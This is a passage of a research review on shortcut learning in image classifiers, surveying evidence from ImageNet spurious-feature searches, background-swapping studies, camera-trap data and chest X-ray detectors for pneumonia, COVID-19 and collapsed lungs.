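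We can learn little about the rest of an image from a figure for one pair. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, 2023) describes image data sets as highly gendered, with differences between men and women even in average colour and pose. Every photograph has an average colour, so even one without a skateboard contains a possible cue for a classifier that has to tell men from women. These cues may be weak, but we can't determine their strength by counting skateboards.

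Researchers can compute prevalence only for attributes that someone has labelled. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues point out in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* that the usual correction methods also ignore biases from unlabelled attributes, and Sarridis (2025) notes in *MAVias* that a visual data set may contain several biases that nobody knows about. Small prevalences can also add up. Zhang, Fryer and colleagues observe in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks* that real-world data sets often contain many correlations between features. If a data set had ten independent cues, each on 8% of the images, about 57% of the images would carry at least one of them.

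The benchmarks therefore represent one extreme, and at least some natural correlations are much rarer. But two pairs of attributes are too few to show that natural cues are usually rare.

### What rare and weak cues do to a network

A network can learn a cue even when it is rare in the training data. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a conspicuous mark on as few as three training images was enough to shift a network's outputs. Kuang and colleagues provide some evidence on a separate question, the size of the resulting errors. They planted cues by giving digits coloured backgrounds and applying different kinds of corruption to the small CIFAR-10 photographs. They then varied how many of the colours or corruptions were tied to a class, and how closely.

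The table shows the accuracy of networks with ordinary training on test images whose cue matched or contradicted the class.

| Cue in the training set | Digits: matching / contradicting | Photographs: matching / contradicting |
|---|---|---|
| All ten cues indicate a class, 98% reliable | 99.6% / 48.5% | 90.0% / 29.4% |
| One cue indicates a class, 98% reliable | 99.3% / 85.3% | 84.7% / 55.9% |
| All ten cues indicate a class, 50% reliable | 97.7% / 91.1% | 80.4% / 62.5% |

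Networks trained without such a link scored 94.1% on the digits and 67.9% on the photographs. The usual benchmark design, in the top row, lowers accuracy by far the most.

A single strong cue still causes errors where it appears. The networks in the middle row scored 90.3% on digits and 65.8% on photographs when the image lacked the strong cue. When the image carried a contradicting cue, their accuracy was five points lower on digits and ten points lower on photographs. If such images make up a few per cent of the images in use, average accuracy will fall by less than half a point, and the harm will again be concentrated in a small group.

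The 50% cue is "low magnitude" only by comparison. With ten equally common classes, its magnitude is about 0.37, well above the 0.1 threshold used for COCO and COMPAS. The experiment may therefore overstate the effect of weak natural cues.

Findings about errors or remedies from one experiment with a planted cue may not hold in another. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best mitigation methods on one benchmark performed poorly on another.

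### The case for leaving a shortcut alone

If the mix in use is the same as the mix in training, the invented bird classifier is 97.0% accurate. Its dependence on the background may even contribute to that accuracy, because water is useful evidence when the bird is blurred. Hermann and colleagues' comparison with an optimal classifier showed that some use of a correlated feature is statistically justified.

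Removing a shortcut can also cause more errors than it prevents. Kuang and colleagues compared ordinary training on CelebA with Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 91.5%, but average accuracy fell from 95.8% to 92.0%. On the 19,962 test images, this means at least 80 more correct answers for blond men and roughly 840 more errors on everyone else, or about ten new errors for each one removed. Based on Luo and colleagues' figures for the same method, the ratio is about five to one.

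For anyone who counts all errors equally and expects the mix of images to stay the same, the model that uses the shortcut is the better choice. In Kuang and colleagues' figures, blond men make up 0.9% of the images, and they would have to make up more than about 8.5% for Group DRO to have the higher average accuracy.

A correlation in the training data can even help a classifier on data that lack it. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports that fairly small amounts of bias in the training set sometimes improved performance on a fair test set. It suggests that the easy cue helps the optimization algorithm find a better solution, until the cue becomes strong enough to overpower the core features. This is a conjecture, and the paper gives no way to predict when the cue will become that strong.

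### Who can say that the correlation will last

People who argue for leaving a shortcut alone assume that the correlation will persist. The correlation between waterbirds and water is more likely to last than one created by accident during data collection, such as a correlation with a photographer's signature. But it still varies from place to place, and it may weaken when a pond freezes.

*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) treats a spurious association as a problem when its relation to the class varies between the environments where people use the model. The survey adds that a model in a changed environment does worse than random guessing. This happened on UrbanCars when both cues mismatched, but an unstable association does not always have that effect, since the invented bird classifier still gets 77.6% right after a complete reversal.

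A classifier that depends on a cue can make errors even when the correlation is stable, because even the training data contains exceptions. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that labels bees on a bird feeder as hummingbirds. It will keep mislabelling the bees even if hummingbirds keep visiting feeders.

This hardly matters for bees, but the same reasoning applies when the exceptions are people. Bell and Wang distinguish the view that models should use only correlations that generalize to unseen data from the view that they should use only correlations that do no harm. A stable link between gender and hair colour is acceptable on the first view alone, but someone who holds the second can object to it because the errors always fall on the same people. More data about the mix cannot resolve this disagreement, which is about whether a few errors on blond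 men should count for more than many errors spread over everyone else.

The factual part of the dispute is easier to settle, because a user can label the class and the cue in a random sample of the images the classifier receives. If the two are mismatched in 5% of images, a sample of 500 will estimate that share to within about two percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from the 14% at which the bird classifier's accuracy falls below 95%. Checking a rare group takes more work. If waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the total, a user would need about 2,500 photographs to find 30 of them. The user would also have to repeat the check as the seasons or the location changed. A developer who releases a classifier to unknown users cannot draw such a sample, and so has no basis for promising that the correlation will hold.

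## Natural shortcuts in photographs

In ordinary photographs, unlike those with planted cues, researchers have to find a misleading cue before they can test for it, and it may be something nobody thought to label. Much of the search has focused on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1,300 training images per class. Many developers train and compare classifiers on ImageNet, so a misleading cue in it can affect many classifiers.

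### Searching a trained network for cues

*Spurious Features Everywhere* describes a search of all 1,000 classes. The search starts from ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, which reduces each image to 2,048 numbers just before answering. To score an image for "hummingbird", the network multiplies each number by a weight for that class and adds up the products. Some products may reflect the bird, and others may reflect something that often appears near it.

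The researchers computed these products for all the training images of a class and applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The score then becomes a sum of separate contributions:

hummingbird score of image x = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + α₂₀₄₈(x)

Each α is the amount one component adds to the score. A component often corresponds to a particular kind of photograph within the class. For hummingbirds, the second component corresponded to photographs with a bird feeder. A feeder was visible in 15% of the class's training images and partly visible in another 15%.

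Those photographs usually contain the bird as well, so the researchers couldn't tell from them what the component responds to. To find out, they used a program that starts from a plain grey image and alters its pixels, within a fixed limit, to make α as large as possible. For the second hummingbird component, the result resembled a feeder without a bird. The researchers used a "robust" network, one trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input, because the same procedure produces meaningless noise in an ordinary network.

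There are too many components for people to check them all, so for each class the researchers took the 128 with the most variation and kept the ten whose generated images the network assigned to the class most confidently. For each component, a machine learning researcher then looked at the generated image, the five training photographs with the highest α, and heatmaps of the regions that contributed most. A component counted as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, all five photographs contained that thing, and the heatmaps mostly missed the object. The inspection took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person reviewed the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

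The count depends heavily on the method. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) examined single units of a robust network instead of combinations of units. They took the five most important units for each of 232 classes and asked five crowdworkers to judge whether each unit responded to the object, to a separate object or to the background. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 units spurious, in 93 classes. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt), all five units were spurious.

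*Spurious Features Everywhere* reports that the *Salient ImageNet* approach found 630 spurious features in 357 classes when applied to all of ImageNet. That is nearly twice as many as the later search found, partly because *Salient ImageNet* used looser criteria. Yet it missed the hummingbird's feeder, the graffiti on freight cars and the eucalyptus around koalas. One reason is that several of the top units for a class often respond to much the same photographs. Neither list includes every spurious cue in ImageNet.

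### Photographs of the cue without the object

A component that responds to feeders is only a candidate shortcut, found in one unusual network. To test it, the researchers looked for real photographs that contained the cue but not the object, such as feeders without birds. Like *Spawrious*, they call a cue harmful if it alone can make a classifier predict the class.

They ranked the 9 million photographs in OpenImages, another public collection, by α and checked the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept the photographs that did not show the object but that three ordinary networks also assigned to the class. This left 77 photographs for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car". Many of the 77 showed red flowers because OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders, so the researchers found more feeder pictures on Flickr.

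They then built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, from 100 of the 322 features, with 75 photographs for each. Two people had to agree that a photograph contained the cue and not the object, and at least two of the four networks had to predict the class. The score for each cue is the area under the curve, or AUC, which for the feeder is

AUC = probability that a random photograph of a hummingbird gets a higher "hummingbird" probability than a random photograph from the cue-only set

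A perfect score is 1, and a classifier that can't tell the two sets apart scores 0.5. Averaged over the 100 cues, the robust network scored 0.630. Three ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet scored 0.803, 0.850 and 0.882, and networks with larger pretraining sets mostly scored somewhat higher. A score of 0.803 means that, given one photograph with the object and one without, the classifier assigns the higher probability to the one without it about one time in five.

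To check that the components were responsible for the dependence, the researchers subtracted the components' positive contributions from the robust network's class scores. Its AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the new errors were on images where cropping had removed the object, such as an ice hockey puck, so the network had earlier classified them correctly by relying on the surroundings.

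This is good evidence of dependence on cues that nobody planted. The photographs are real, so clumsy editing can't explain the errors. But a photograph entered the test set only if at least two networks had already misclassified it. For that reason, and because the AUC compares probabilities instead of counting wrong answers, a classifier with an AUC of 0.8 could mislabel more or less than a fifth of the feeders it is shown.

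It is also not always clear what counts as an error. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include neither bird feeders nor eucalyptus, so the classifier has no correct label to give when one of these appears alone. Mistaking bees on feeders for hummingbirds is more clearly an error, because "bee" is one of the classes. "Fountain" is also a class, and *Spurious Features Everywhere* reports that networks mistake many fountains with water jets for fireboats. Water jets appear more often in the training photographs of fireboats than in those of fountains.

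### Altering the background

A different way to measure dependence is to alter the suspected region of a photograph and leave the object alone. Singla and Feizi did this with random noise. For each feature, they took the 65 training images that activated it most and used its heatmap m as a mask, so that the noise z fell mainly on that region:

altered image = x + σ · (z ⊙ m)

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and σ sets the strength of the noise. They used noise instead of blacking out the region because a large black patch alone might cause a network trained on normal photographs to fail.

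Drakes are one of the clearest examples. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognized them with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. The effect of noise on spurious regions varied widely across other classes. The network had perfect accuracy on both ostriches and triumphal arches without noise, but very strong noise on the spurious regions reduced it to about 40% for the arches and almost to zero for the ostriches.

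Across all the classes, noise on spurious regions did about as much damage as noise on core regions in each of four ordinary networks. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks don't distinguish between the two. They also found 34 classes in which noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This criterion is loose, because it compares a class's most damaging spurious feature with its least damaging core feature. Each feature was also tested on the images in which it was strongest. The experiment shows that the networks depend on spurious features, but few users will submit a photograph with noise only in a spurious region.

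Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, replaced whole backgrounds. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds, fish and vehicles, with 450 test images each. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In one version the new background came from the same class, and in another from a class chosen at random. The measure of dependence is

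background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random-class backgrounds

The images with same-class backgrounds and those with random backgrounds contain the same cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them leaves out most of the damage that editing does. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Comparing the originals with the random backgrounds would have shown a loss of about 20 points, only six of which were due to the background's class.

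Networks trained on all of ImageNet had gaps of 6 to 14 points, and networks trained on only the nine classes had gaps of 13 to 22. Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations for the difference. Training with finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and using more images made no noticeable difference, so the cause remains unclear. The more accurate networks in their comparison were better at using the background and less easily misled by it.

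The study's most quoted figure is a worst case. For 87.5% of the objects, a search found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. Even the most misleading insect background caused errors on only 52% of the other objects, and most backgrounds caused far fewer.

A less well-known result from the same paper is more relevant to everyday use. Xiao and colleagues compared the network's answer for each original photograph with its answers for the object on a random background and for the background alone. The network got about 35% of the photographs right only with their own background. The original background seemed to turn a right answer into a wrong one in only a few photographs. The 35% may be too high, because pasting itself also lowers accuracy. Still, the background helped far more often than it hurt in ImageNet's own photographs, as expected where the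 correlation holds.

Later researchers still have to choose what replaces the original background. *Noise or Signal* used black for its object-only images, while *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) pastes its control objects onto black, white and random-noise backgrounds. With three neutral backgrounds, researchers can check whether a drop in accuracy comes from losing the original scene or from one particular replacement.

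### The watermark on the cartons

Li and colleagues, who planted two cues in their UrbanCars images, also found an unintentional cue in ImageNet. Many training images of the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or of someone who works there. The pictures probably came from suppliers' web pages.

None of the carton images in ImageNet's validation set, which most developers use for testing, has this watermark. A ResNet-50 classified 48% of those images correctly, compared with 76% across all classes. To test whether it was relying on the watermark, Li and colleagues added a transparent one to every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. Their watermark repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut". They could use any word because the networks responded to a watermark regardless of its text.

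Accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points to 88%, but accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across the models tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points, and even models pretrained on billions of images were affected.

The rise on cartons is strong evidence that the models depend on the watermark. The overall fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because a watermark also covers part of the picture. In the ResNet-50, the average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 26.7. Averaged across the models, it rose by 1.7 points, while accuracy fell by 10.7. Many of the new errors were therefore probably not "carton" answers, and some of the fall may be unrelated to the carton shortcut.

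The watermark is a natural cue, but Li and colleagues added it to the test images, so ImageNet-W measures errors on altered photographs. The original 48% may be more informative about real use, since those photographs are unaltered. Li and colleagues attribute the low figure to the missing watermark, which would mean that the network fails on ordinary boxes because it learned to look for the text. That is plausible, but "carton" could also be a hard class. Training the same network on the same cartons with the watermarks removed would help separate the two explanations.

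### Returning a few natural examples

Yang and colleagues, who found that networks can learn a planted pattern from three images, ran a similar test with natural scenery. They used NICO++, a collection of photographs with 60 object classes and six contexts, including autumn, grass, water and dim light.

In each trial, the researchers removed every photograph with one context, such as autumn, from the training set. They then put back a few that all showed the same object, such as aeroplanes, so every autumn photograph in the training set contained an aeroplane. They trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on this set, then tested it on autumn photographs of other objects and counted how many it labelled as aeroplanes. They repeated the procedure five times for each number of photographs put back.

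Returning ten photographs to the training set, less than 0.02% of the total, caused a statistically significant increase in errors in five of the nine trials. Chance would rarely produce that many significant results. The other four trials showed no significant increase, and a significant increase can still mean only a few more errors.

The researchers created the correlation by choosing which photographs to return, though they didn't edit the photographs or select test images for having fooled a network. In an ordinary collection, other objects would also appear in autumn scenes, giving the network evidence against the shortcut. The test therefore shows that networks can learn a rare correlation from natural scenery, but not how often ordinary data contain such a consistent one.

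### Animals in front of new cameras

The experiments so far begin with a cue and look for its effects. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) instead begins with images from real use. They come from camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to take pictures when heat or movement triggers them. Because each camera stays in one place, its background hardly changes. No photographer chooses the subject, so some animals are blurred, half hidden or partly out of frame.

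The data set has 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 kinds of animal. Beery and colleagues trained a network on images taken at ten locations on even-numbered days. They tested it on images from the same ten locations on odd-numbered days and from nine new locations. They used the remaining location to decide when to stop training. The table gives the share of images the network got wrong, leaving out empty frames.

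| What the network received | Known locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

On whole images, including empty frames, the classifier's error rate was 20.8% at the original cameras and 41.1% at new ones. Biologists who moved such a classifier to new cameras could expect it to make about twice as many mistakes.

It is less clear that the background is to blame. A classifier could easily learn a shortcut from these images, because each location has its own mix of species. If one camera mostly records coyotes, the rocks in front of it predict "coyote", and relying on them would help at that location but cause errors elsewhere. But new locations also differ in lighting, camera type, distance and viewing angle. Beery and colleagues think the overall mix of species is unlikely to explain the difference in performance,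 because it was similar in the two test sets.

Cropping the images removed most of the scenery and cut the gap between the error rates at new and known locations from 22 points to 11. But it lowered both error rates, and the rate at new locations was still 2.4 times the rate at known ones, compared with 2.2 times before cropping. This suggests that scenery was not the only cause of the failures, although the cropped images still included some background. The mistakes that the paper describes include two that don't seem to come from the background. The network took one bobcat for a domestic cat and another, in an unusual pose, for a raccoon.

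Training on more photographs from the same locations improved accuracy at new locations only slightly. The network correctly identified 80.6% of the cropped animals there when trained on a quarter of the images from each training location, 83.0% with half, and 83.4% with all of them. Whether the training images came from two locations or ten also made little difference, although Beery and colleagues expect that far more than ten would help. Systems that only had to find the animal, without naming it, handled new locations much better.

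Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy in a new region sometimes falls "catastrophically", both because the backgrounds change and because some species there are absent from the classifier's training data. *WildIng* (2026) studies classifiers under such geographical changes, using the *Terra Incognita* images and others from the African savanna. The difficulties it lists include poor light at night, motion blur, vegetation in front of the animal and animals too close to the lens.

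The camera-trap results show that errors rise on images from ordinary use, but they do not show which feature caused the rise. An experimenter could test the background's role by pasting the same animals onto backgrounds from known and new locations, as *Noise or Signal* did with objects from ImageNet.

### How much of a drop is due to shortcuts

Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, tried to identify which images account for the drop in accuracy on new data. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the original test set and three newer collections with the same ten classes. Nobody had chosen the newer images to fool a network. Average accuracy was 83% on the original test set and 71%, 69% and 57% on the others.

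For each image, they averaged the class probabilities p from a group of networks that differed only in their random starting points, and computed the entropy of the result:

entropy = −Σ over classes j of p_j · ln p_j

The entropy is 0 when all the networks assign probability 1 to the same class and about 2.3 when they spread their probability evenly over all ten classes. Averaging the entropy over training gives each image a "confusion score", which can be computed without labels.

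An ordinary shortcut should produce confident mistakes, and the researchers found some among the images with low scores. Ships usually appear against the sea, and the networks agreed in classifying some aeroplanes over water as ships. But such mistakes formed only a small cluster. Most of the fall in accuracy came from images with high scores, on which the networks were undecided. Many of these images were grey, had unusual colours or didn't show the parts that identify the object, such as an aeroplane's wings.

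On this evidence, a strong link between a background and one wrong class explains only a small part of the drop. Weaker links may explain more of it. A white background is fairly common in the photographs of cars, ships, birds and deer, so it may make a network more likely to choose any of those classes wrongly. Şimşek and colleagues identified these patterns by looking at the images and did not change the backgrounds, so they could not measure how many errors each kind of link caused. CIFAR-10 photographs are also tiny, so an object's identifying parts are more likely to be missing or unclear.

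### Whether explanations reveal an unknown cue

A developer whose classifier fails at new locations might use an explanation method, a tool that indicates what a trained network bases its answers on, to find out why. A well-known early demonstration used one to show that a network was identifying wolves by the snow behind them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such tools help someone who doesn't already suspect a particular spurious correlation.

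The study compared three types of explanation method. Feature attribution produces a heatmap of the pixels that most affected the classifier's answer. Concept activation measures how strongly an answer depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an answer.

The researchers planted cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs so that they would know the right answer in advance. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They classed a network as dependent on a cue if adding the cue changed the network's answer to the linked class in more than 85% of cases, and as normal if no cue did so in more than 10%.

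When a network that depended on the tag was given a tagged image, the heatmaps highlighted the tag. For the hand X-rays, their similarity to a map of the tag alone was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the heatmaps of normal networks also highlighted the tag, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61, so a user could easily mistake a normal network for a dependent one. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur, and concept activation failed to detect it even when the researchers tested for it directly.

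Detection is harder when the user has no image with the cue or no reason to pick one. The researchers compared the heatmaps of dependent and normal networks on clean images and concluded that the difference would not alert anyone. The maps did differ, with rather low similarity, around 0.3 to 0.4, for three of the four heatmap methods. But in practice a developer has no normal network to compare with.

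Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for a classifier that relied on a spurious correlation was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three types of explanation, so the explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. When the researchers told participants which cues to look out for, only those who used concept activation rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

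*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. It proposes a way to score every type of method on that task so that researchers can compare them directly. The disagreement is partly about how to judge success, since a method's output can contain information about a cue even when people don't notice it.

In the ImageNet searches, a program collects photographs that share a feature, a person decides whether the feature belongs to the object, and a separate test checks whether the feature affects the classifier's answers. This reduces the problem because nobody has to judge from one heatmap whether a classifier is sound. The method uncovered a cue as unexpected as graffiti on freight cars.

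These searches still rely on features that a person can see and locate. Singla and Feizi note that their method may miss cues such as gender, which have no specific location in the image, and a blurred background would probably be difficult to detect too. They found more spurious features among the fourth and fifth most important units of each class than among the higher-ranked ones, so checking more than five units per class would probably have revealed more.

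## Natural shortcuts in medical images

The camera-trap results did not show why errors rise at a new location, and the cause is also unclear when a classifier is used at a new hospital. Medical images are better suited to answering this question because hospitals often record each image's source and the patient's condition. Researchers have used these records to link some drops in accuracy to particular cues.

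### How illness and imaging become linked

A patient who is too unstable to travel to the radiology department gets a chest X-ray in bed from a portable machine, so the look of a portable X-ray predicts illness. Some hospitals admit sicker patients than others, and images differ between hospitals because of their machines, their image processing, and the style of the markers that technicians use to show left and right. Treatment adds tubes and drains to the image, which show that a doctor has already made a diagnosis.

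Developers create more spurious correlations when they assemble a data set. If they take all the images of a new disease from one source and all the healthy ones from another, any difference between the sources predicts the disease perfectly. The labels can also vary by hospital. As *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes, the labels in public collections such as ChestX-ray14 came from radiologists' written reports, and nobody verified them image by image. A hospital whose radiologists mention pneumonia whenever a patient might have it will therefore seem to have more cases.

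### Pneumonia detectors that recognize the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) compared chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

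They trained a convolutional network on images from NIH, Mount Sinai, or both, and tested it on other patients. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that the network gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it.

| Training images | New patients from the same source | The other large source | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
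| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Zech and colleagues trained a network on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on each source separately. Its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as for the networks trained on one source, even though training on both seems to produce a much better classifier.

The pooled figure can be higher than both of its parts because most of the sick patients in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai and most of the healthy ones from the NIH. Going by the rates of pneumonia, about 73% of all sick–healthy pairs combine a sick Mount Sinai patient with a healthy NIH patient. In another 25%, both patients come from the same source. A rule that scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets the mixed pairs right and has to guess on the others:

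AUC from the hospital alone ≈ 0.73 + ½ × 0.25 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues tested such a rule, which ignores the lungs entirely, and measured 0.861.

A network can easily learn this rule. When the researchers trained one to identify the source of an image, it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal left–right markers were particularly influential, but the network didn't need them. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Cropping out the marker would therefore leave most of the information that identifies the source.

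To test whether pneumonia detectors use the signature, Zech and colleagues varied how well it predicted the disease. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each large source, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%, changing only how the cases were divided between the sources.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the two training sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
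| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The signature occurs naturally in the images, and the researchers controlled only its correlation with the disease. As that correlation grew stronger in either direction, the networks' test scores rose on images from the training sources, but the advantage disappeared on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the signature.

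The evidence that the shortcut made the classifier worse for patients in Indiana is weaker. All four unbalanced sets gave a lower AUC there than the balanced one, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest AUC and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced set. In the original comparison, the network trained on both sources had a higher AUC in Indiana than either of the other two networks, again with wide margins. Much of the fall in its AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore comes from an inflated starting figure.

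An inflated figure can still mislead a hospital deciding whether to use a classifier. Zech and colleagues set the threshold on each test set so that the network would catch 95% of pneumonia cases. The network wrongly flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia in the pooled test set, but 77% in Indiana and 77% at the NIH, where much of its training data came from.

The networks trained on a single source had no second hospital to tell apart from the first, so their drop in performance needs a different explanation. Part of it reflects how hard the test images were. The Mount Sinai network's AUC fell from 0.802 on Mount Sinai images to 0.717 on NIH images, but the network trained on NIH images reached only 0.750 on them. Mount Sinai's patients were also about 16 years older on average than the NIH's, and most of its images came from portable machines. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's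 images counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility. Zech and colleagues say they could not fully assess what else contributed.

A shortcut can also exist inside one hospital. Another of their networks identified whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%), so the machine was a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers did not test whether their pneumonia detector used this clue. If it did, that would have raised its score on an ordinary test at Mount Sinai without helping the doctors there,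 who already know which department a patient is in.

### COVID-19 and the left–right marker

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the groups had taken their positive and negative images from different sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to see what such networks learn.

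The first data set combined 408 COVID-19 images, mostly cropped from scientific publications, with 112,120 images from the NIH. The second was meant to be fairer because its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images came from the same region of Spain. But the negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each of two data sets and tested them on both. They report AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the training data set, but 0.76 and 0.70 on the other data set. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The networks therefore lost about half of their advantage over guessing in one direction and about 60% in the other, so taking the images from one region had not solved the problem.

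The researchers tested some other possible causes of the drop. Simpler networks did no better on new data, so network size did not explain it. The task itself might also have changed. Images chosen for publication probably show clear signs of disease, whereas the Spanish patients were identified by a laboratory test and may have had normal-looking lungs. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

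The researchers then looked for the cues. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the left–right markers, the edges of the image or the shoulders. Because heatmaps alone are weak evidence, the researchers also altered images by hand, swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image and comparing the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size.

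The marker had a much larger effect than nearly all the random patches. In the paper's example, the negative image's probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%, while the positive image's probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images, raised the probability from about 0.001% to 0.8%. These are large changes in the network's output, but only the first brought it close to reversing its answer. The experiment shows that the network depends on the marker, but not how much of the fall in AUC the marker caused.

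Some cues also appeared in both data sets. Patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in each, and a network could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. Shortcuts may therefore explain some of the remaining accuracy on the other data set. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They infer this by attributing the whole drop in accuracy to shortcuts, but differences in the patients or the severity of their illness could account for part of it.

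Image quality may be another cue. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, the data set contains that shortcut. The tests found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain shortcuts that nobody built a detector for, but the comparison suggests that careful collection can prevent some shortcuts.

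Most of these networks probably never reached patients. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models, and names shortcut learning as a major reason.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray, while the collapse can be subtle. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that most of the X-rays labelled as pneumothorax in their data showed a drain. On the cases without a drain, a classifier performed far worse than its overall result suggested.

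Overall AUC, like average accuracy, can hide poor performance on one group. In an invented example, 75% of the cases have drains, and the classifier's AUC against the same healthy patients is 0.95 for cases with drains and 0.75 for those without. The overall AUC is then 0.90. The patients without drains most need a correct answer, because the others are already receiving treatment.

Testing at another hospital may not expose this problem. Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so the correlation between drain and label should hold at most hospitals. Zech and colleagues warned that classifiers relying on common medical practice could generalize well and still be of little clinical use. They gave the example of an emergency department, where a classifier might miss an undiagnosed collapsed lung because nobody had put in a drain yet.

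The classifier's lower performance on cases without drains does not prove that it uses the drains. A small lung collapse may heal without a drain, so the cases without drains may be harder to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list subtle visual features as a separate reason why a classifier may do badly on part of a class.

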